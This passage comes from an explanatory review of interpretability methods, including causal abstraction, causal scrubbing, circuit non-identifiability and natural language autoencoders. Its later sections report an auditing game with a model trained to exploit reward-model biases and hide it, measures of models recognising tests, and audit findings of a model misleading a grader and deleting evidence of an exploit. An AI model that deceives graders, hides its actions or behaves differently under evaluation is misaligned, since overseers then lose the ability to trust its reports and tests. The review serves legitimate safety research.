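| $a + b + c$ | 16 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The last column uses the paper's example input, which can't distinguish $a + b$ from $b + c$. The two accounts agree whenever $a$ and $c$ change by the same amount, which is 3 in this case. With numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10, this happens in only 6.7% of pairs. Swaps that can't distinguish two accounts are probably much more common in ordinary text, where many properties occur together.

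Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, held this contest inside GPT-2 Small, which they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Instead of testing single neurons, they trained a rotation of the residual stream to find 256 directions that carry each candidate sum. Their score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer:

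$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[N(x \leftarrow x') = A(x \leftarrow x')\right]$$

$D$ is a set of input pairs, $N(x \leftarrow x')$ is the network's answer on $x$ after a swap from $x'$, and $A(x \leftarrow x')$ is the account's prediction. The term in the sum is 1 if the prediction matches the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and at layer 11 only the total was left. Between those layers, $a + b$ scored higher than the other two pairs. That makes sense, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has $a$ but not $c$ when it reaches $b$. However, no pair fitted perfectly, and the team concludes that the model represents different sums on different inputs.

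One account, that the chosen directions hold the total, scored perfectly in every layer. But this is almost no evidence of how the model adds, since any directions that carry enough information to determine the answer will pass. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also count how many inputs an account explains with real intermediate steps. They find that accounts that explain more inputs this way tend to be less accurate.

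### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the idea to whole algorithms. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

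$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's state. In the adding example, $i$ inserts the unit's activation from (4, 5, 7), $\omega(i)$ sets $a + b$ to 9, and both routes must end at 12.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping set of components. Descriptions of neurons need the stricter version because they are claims about particular neurons.

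*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses interchange interventions to distinguish two accounts of how Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months. To count six months on from August, a model could move around a circle of twelve, or it could add 8 and 6 to get 14 and convert that to February. Both methods give the same answer. The paper concludes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

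### Testing a whole account at once

Interchange interventions often test one variable at a time. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests a complete account by making every swap the account permits.

Suppose a model takes three numbers as input and outputs "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. According to the account under test, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third number is irrelevant. The program can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is above 3, and components that are irrelevant under the account can take their activations from random inputs. The program works backwards from the output and makes all these swaps together. If the account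 is right, the model should perform as well as before.

The team tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Their account had three parts: which attention heads inform the output, how two of them check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, and how another checks that no bracket closes too early. The score is 100% if the loss (the model's average error) stays the same and 0% if it rises to what the model would get with shuffled labels. The first part combined with either of the others scored 88% or 84%, and all three together scored 72%. At 72%, the loss was 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 a model would get by giving every sequence the same probability of being balanced.

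Causal scrubbing also exposed a gap in a popular account of induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text (after "Mary Smith ... Mary", they promote "Smith"). A simple version of the account scored 35%. Letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with other changes, raised the score to 86%. But part of such a gain can come from making a weaker claim. An account that lets information flow along more paths permits fewer swaps, and one in which everything matters permits none and scores 100%.

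*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the method on programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the post compares 24 accounts of it, one for each possible order. All 24 predict the same answers. The correct order and the equivalent one with the first two digits reversed both had a loss of about 0, and the loss grew as more steps were wrong. So scrubbing can separate accounts with identical outputs if they spell out their steps. Scrubbing an account whose only step is "sort the list" can't show which sorting algorithm the model uses.

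The method can also accept an account that is simply false. In another example, a program adds several numbers, the last of which is always −1 or 1, and then wrongly adds 2. The false account says that the last number is ignored, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Swap of the last number | How often | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 2 |
| From 1 to −1 | 25% | 0 |
| From −1 to 1 | 25% | 4 |

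The average error is still 2, so the false account gets a perfect score. Replies to the post suggest comparing each scrubbed output with the model's original output, or searching for the permitted swap that does the most damage. Either method would expose the false account here, because half the swaps change the program's answer.

A harder problem is that scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the test data. If every test sentence has only one noun, "the subject is plural" and "the latest noun is plural" permit the same swaps.

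Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the causal scrubbing test, later wrote that existing explanations had scored poorly on it, and that this had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone can explain models beyond toy examples very faithfully, and would judge methods by how useful they are on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that published accounts of small models doing modular arithmetic had done quite well on the test.

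### Turning words into a test

These methods need variables and predictions, but most automatic descriptions are sentences. Take the claim that the model answers the Dallas question by working out the state first. To test it, someone has to specify:

1. a variable and its possible values (the state, which could be Texas, California and so on)
2. how the prompt determines the variable (it is the state that contains the named city)
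3. which components hold it, and at which token
4. how the answer depends on it (the answer is that state's capital)
5. what shouldn't matter, and which prompts the claim covers.

If the claim is correct, inserting the activations of the "state" components from a prompt about Oakland into the Dallas prompt should change the answer to "Sacramento". If the model instead uses a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the answer should stay "Austin".

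The third item is difficult because a circuit found on the Dallas prompt might contain a "Texas" group but no neurons for California. Inserting that group's activations from the Oakland prompt would mostly just switch "Texas" off. To test the claim about states, the researcher also needs the neurons that represent other states. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns more generally that researchers who test the wrong match between variables and components may miss real structure.

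Ordinary descriptions also leave gaps. "Raises the score of 'Austin'" leaves out the size of the increase, the prompts on which it occurs, and what happens when the component is inactive. Anyone who fills these gaps after seeing the results can make almost any description fit them. The conversion should therefore be complete before the experiments start, and rival descriptions should go through the same procedure. Someone should also check that the test addresses the claim, since some of HyVE's plans didn't.

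### Many accounts can pass

Even exact accounts can be hard to tell apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched a tiny network for every explanation that met the usual standards. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The team looked for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, a circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. Next, they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

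The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is both much larger and trained on far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would dominate. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

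The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count as separate explanations, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so few experiments can tell explanations apart. But the most important result, that two different algorithms passed the same causal test perfectly in one network, doesn't depend on the counts.

The choice between two explanations arguably doesn't matter if they predict and control the network equally well in every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention a parallel in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. However, explanations that agree on the experiments run so far may still disagree on the next one.

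Flexible mappings make the problem worse. Pîslar and colleagues allowed only a rotation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction permits more complicated mappings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task if the mapping is unrestricted. One condition is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the required output.

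This also happens in practice. The team took Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the gift task ("Kristi gave it to"), and tested the account that a variable records the order in which the names appear and the model uses it to choose the recipient. IIA reached 100% when the mapping was a neural network of up to eight layers, because the mapping had in effect learned to do the task itself.

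However, the theorem only shows that a suitable mapping exists, not that it will work on new data. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. Simple mappings also gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of a linear mapping rose roughly in line with the model's ability during training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear mapping may contribute to the score itself.

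Descriptions of named neurons are less vulnerable, because researchers can swap the neurons' activations directly without learning a mapping. But a true account may fail this test if the network also stores the variable elsewhere.

### What can break a tie

The best way to choose between rival accounts is to test their predictions about an experiment that neither was based on. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

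A correct prediction supports an account only if the prediction would be hard to make without that account. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer*, asked agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that just read the transcript. Any comparison of rival accounts therefore needs a baseline predictor that sees only the text.

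Rival accounts can also be tested on prompts unlike the original ones. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this for the gift task in GPT-2 Small. Patching one attention head restored the model's preference for the right name on both the original prompts (a recovery of 1.02, where 1 is complete) and reworded ones (0.96). Sparse autoencoder features for particular names had a much weaker effect on the output with the reworded prompts, even where they still activated in the same way. A description of what activates a component can therefore hold on new prompts when a description of its role in producing the output doesn't.

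Philosophers of science have longer lists of what makes an explanation good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies several of these "explanatory virtues" to interpretability, including Thomas Kuhn's five: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The paper warns that different measures of simplicity may rank explanations differently. One such measure is conciseness, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down (its description length).

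Description length can be combined with accuracy by adding the bits needed to correct an account's mistakes to the bits needed to state it. Suppose two accounts predict yes/no outcomes, and one takes 40 bits and is right 90% of the time, while the other takes 100 bits and is right 98% of the time.

| Interventions | Short account: bits for text + mistakes | Long account: bits for text + mistakes |
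|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 + 47 = **87** | 100 + 14 = 114 |
| 200 | 40 + 94 = 134 | 100 + 28 = **128** |

The extra detail justifies its length only when enough evidence supports it. A list of the 200 outcomes would take 200 bits and predict nothing new. Penalising length would also count against the mappings that fit random networks, if their many weights were included in the length.

Brevity is an imperfect criterion. An account's length in bits depends on the coding scheme, and a scheme based on a language model's probabilities would give familiar phrases shorter codes than accurate but unusual ones. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Length is more useful for limiting how much memorised information an account can contain than for choosing between accounts that differ in how well they predict.

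Statistical tests address the more basic question of whether an account does better than chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a circuit with randomly sampled ones. If a circuit were more faithful than only 90% of random circuits, the probability that it would beat all 50 in a random sample would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomising the network instead. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks, counts how many score at least as high as the real one, and calculates

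$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 99 randomised networks does as well, $p$ is 0.01. If every randomised network reaches 100%, as the random Pythia models did with the most flexible mappings, $p$ is 1 and even a perfect score is no evidence for the account. Neither test compares two accounts, so rival accounts must still be compared directly.

### A contest between two descriptions

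The design below combines these methods, and none of these teams has run it. It uses the subject-verb agreement task, for which Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama. A group of these neurons at the last token might encode whether the subject is singular or plural (the "subject" description) or whether the most recent noun is (the "latest noun" description). The two descriptions are equivalent on "The parents", where the subject is also the most recent noun.

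The test sentence is "The secretary near the car", where the model should prefer "has" to "have". A program inserts the group's activations from other sentences:

| Activations taken from | "Subject" predicts | "Latest noun" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The secretaries near the car | have | has |
| The secretary near the cars | has | have |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | have |

Only the first two rows distinguish the descriptions. The contest should use these rows equally often so that neither description gains an advantage when a group has no effect. In that case the answer would always stay "has", and each description would be right half the time.

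Both descriptions cover the same neurons, so neither can gain an advantage from a better choice of components. Their writers see the same sentences and results. The organisers withhold the test swaps, which include new nouns and another sentence pattern from the benchmark, "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular and the most recent noun is plural. Each description is limited to, say, 40 words. Before the swaps are made, the same language model turns both descriptions into predictions, using the same instructions.

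Suppose the descriptions disagree on 40 swaps and "subject" is right on 30. If they were equally good, "subject" would be right on 30 or more about 0.1% of the time. Swaps that share nouns or a sentence pattern aren't fully independent, so the real evidence would be somewhat weaker.

Three baselines help interpret the result. The first repeats the swaps with random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layers, to check that the prediction succeeds because of this particular group. In the second, a language model writes a description in a single pass from a fixed set of results, with the same word limit. An agent that runs many more experiments should beat that description. The third is a reader who makes predictions from the sentences alone.

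The program should also record how much each swap changes the difference between the logits of "has" and "have", since a small group may shift the preference without reversing it. If changing either noun shifts this difference by a similar amount, the group probably carries both signals, and neither description is complete.

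## What have these descriptions helped people find?

Another way to judge a description is by whether it leads to a discovery. This is most convincing when people can check the discovery without relying on the description, and when simpler tools would have missed it.

### Harmful medical advice

An automated search by the research lab Transluce found a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about medication. Transluce also reworded parts of the prompt in over 150 ways that kept its general meaning. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%, depending on the wording. To find out what differed inside the model, Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for each variant and used ADAG to sort the neurons into 20 groups and describe them.

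Two groups stood out. One, labelled "pills safety redirect", tended to contribute more on variants with fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.70), and the other on variants with more harmful answers (+0.71). Each correlation accounts for about half of the variation in harmful answers between variants.

A group could correlate with harmful answers just because it responds to a word that affects the answer by some other route. The team therefore altered the groups on the original prompt, generated 50 answers for each change, and had a language model judge them. Altering either of the two groups changed the rate of harmful answers in the direction its correlation predicted, and the largest changes were far too big to be chance. (Some changes also made more of the answers incoherent, up to about a fifth.)

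This check was necessary because three other groups mostly had the opposite effect from the one their correlations suggested. For example, the model gave fewer harmful answers without the group labelled "medication safety deflection", although that label sounds protective.

The groups were more useful here than their labels. The second main group responds to a dismissive word in the prompt, and its label is little more than that word. Someone comparing the 150 variants might have noticed without ADAG that the word mattered, though the paper doesn't test this. ADAG contributed by identifying neurons that affect the answer. Since the team altered them on only one prompt, we don't know whether they matter for other harmful requests.

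### A search through Wikipedia

While Arora and colleagues started from a known problem, Patel and colleagues used their pipeline to look for anything surprising. They took 1,000 short Wikipedia snippets, avoiding those where the next word was too predictable, and annotated an attribution graph for each. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers used the ratings to choose ten to review themselves, two of which they found interesting.

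In one example, Gemma 2 2B continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups for rivers and streams are active, although the snippet doesn't mention water. When the model writes more, it produces "Fork of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. In the other example, the model has to name the Academy Award that an animated film won. The graph has separate groups for animation, documentaries and other categories, which suggests that the model promotes several possible answers in parallel.

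The team used interventions to test the groups in its state capitals task, but it doesn't report doing so for either interpretation here. The rivers also have a simpler explanation, since many rivers have a "North Fork" and the model may need river features just to produce "Fork", without any plan for the words after it.

Nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs, so two out of ten can't be used to estimate how many are interesting. The researchers also didn't review ten random graphs for comparison, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 chose well. The search shows that annotation at this scale is affordable. The 1,000 annotations would cost around $50, plus the cost of the ratings, while annotating the graphs by hand could take over 1,000 hours.

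### A model with a hidden motive

In an auditing game, researchers plant something in a model and see whether an investigator can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

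The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model had learned that these biases were documented flaws in reward models, not just list odd behaviours. An auditor with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), but no access to the training data, won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

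This is some of the best evidence that NLA descriptions can be useful, because the researchers knew the right answer and compared auditors with and without the tool. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and parts of the set-up made its task easier. The researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. NLAs trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the motive, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the older rules undervalued it. That seems reasonable, but it favours tools like NLAs.

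The NLA also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the fictional study. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge rather than that of the model being described. Here both models knew about the study, so a description that mentions it helps the auditor whichever model's knowledge it reflects. But such a description doesn't prove that the activation contained information about the study.

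Searching the training data could work just as well. When the auditor had only the part of the data that contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately, so the NLA gave no benefit. The auditor did worse with access to all the training data because it mainly searched the later stages, and the NLA did help in that setting. The NLA mainly helped connect a behaviour to its cause, and it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found in any setting.

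Auditors will often have a fine-tuned version of a model and an NLA trained on the original. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The word appeared in descriptions from the original models' NLAs at 14% to 27% of positions, with no further training. Reusing an NLA is useful because training a new one for each version would cost more than the audit.

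### Does a model recognise a test?

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests. They generated NLA descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if at least one description indicated that the model was being evaluated.

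By this measure, Opus was test-aware on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of coding tasks. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Opus takes destructive actions while coding, although it never said during that test that it suspected anything. The figure was under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the team checked whether the measure changed when it should. Pushing the model's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The team also made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences could be noise.

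Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but that state might not be a belief about being tested. Some descriptions name SWE-bench, and a model could recognise a familiar format without inferring why it was given the task. Making the prompt more realistic would also remove the familiar format, so this check can't distinguish recognising the format from believing that the task is a test.

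The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as test-aware. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly indicating a test, $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or 22%, of transcripts would count as test-aware. The low figure for real conversations suggests that such errors are much rarer there, but coding tasks might cause more of them. Transcripts from Claude Code are therefore a fairer comparison. Only 2 of 50 counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the 26% is unlikely to be mostly random error.

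The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether Opus would use blackmail, Opus said it suspected it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA measure flagged, apparently because the 50 random tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not as the probability that a model believes it is being tested.

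### What audits have found

AI companies have also used descriptions to audit models before release. They publish some of the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. NLAs were part of the same audit and are now common in such work, according to Bazzani and Mossing.

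The table separates what the NLA descriptions suggested from the other evidence in these two papers on NLAs.

| Model | What the descriptions suggested | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | It answered English prompts in Russian and other languages because it took the users for non-native speakers | Training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language |
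| Opus 4.6 | It worked out a sum itself and reported 491, ignoring a faulty tool that returned 492 | An attribution graph in which the model's own answer outweighs the tool's |
| Opus 4.6 | It planned a rhyme in advance | Steering with an edited description changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Opus 4.6 | It gave even numbers because it expected a reward for them | Steering made odd numbers more common, but the behaviour was fragile |
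| Mythos Preview | It falsely declared that it had used no macro, to mislead a grader | The script shows the macro and the false statement, but not the motive |
| Mythos Preview | It removed evidence of an exploit to avoid detection | The removal is visible, but not the motive |
| Opus 4.8 | It reasoned about a grader that the prompt didn't mention | None |

The language case is the most useful of these because it led to a specific fault that engineers could fix. In all five transcripts the team looked at, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model switched to it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, which they later found. Retraining the model without those examples would better test whether they caused the problem.

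The last three findings may matter most for safety, but their claims about motives rest on the text alone. The transcript is enough to show that the model hid evidence, and that is worrying whatever the motive. The description adds the claim that the model represented the act as concealment, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has similar findings, including signs that the model recognised some of its actions as wrong and reasoned silently about grading. In their work on predicting the effects of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such cases have no known right answer, and that system cards usually include caveats about how far to trust the tools.

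### Would simpler methods have worked?

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether anyone needed an NLA to think of these explanations. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated, including the language switching and the ignored tool, to two Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper appeared. They then asked the models for five possible causes of each behaviour. In every case, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, and was usually the first.

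The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions of the behaviours, which may have given the models unintended clues. The result still weakens the claim that NLAs suggest explanations people would otherwise miss. NLAs would then be more useful for helping people choose between plausible guesses.

In the team's main experiment, a program looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30 answers. An agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and one interpretability tool.

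None of the tools (NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders) improved the agent's predictions for either model under study, and this held for agents based on models from three companies. In tests on Gemma with various settings, the tools changed the agent's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

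This fits with the NLA's success in the auditing game. A planted secret can stand out in a description because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. In the prompt-editing experiment, the cause was always in the prompt, where an agent reading the transcript could already see it. The agents also weren't allowed to intervene on the model, so the experiment didn't test combining descriptions with steering. But when the suspected cause is in the prompt, editing the prompt is a better starting point than an NLA, because it measures the cause's effect directly and a full investigation costs only about $1 to $2.
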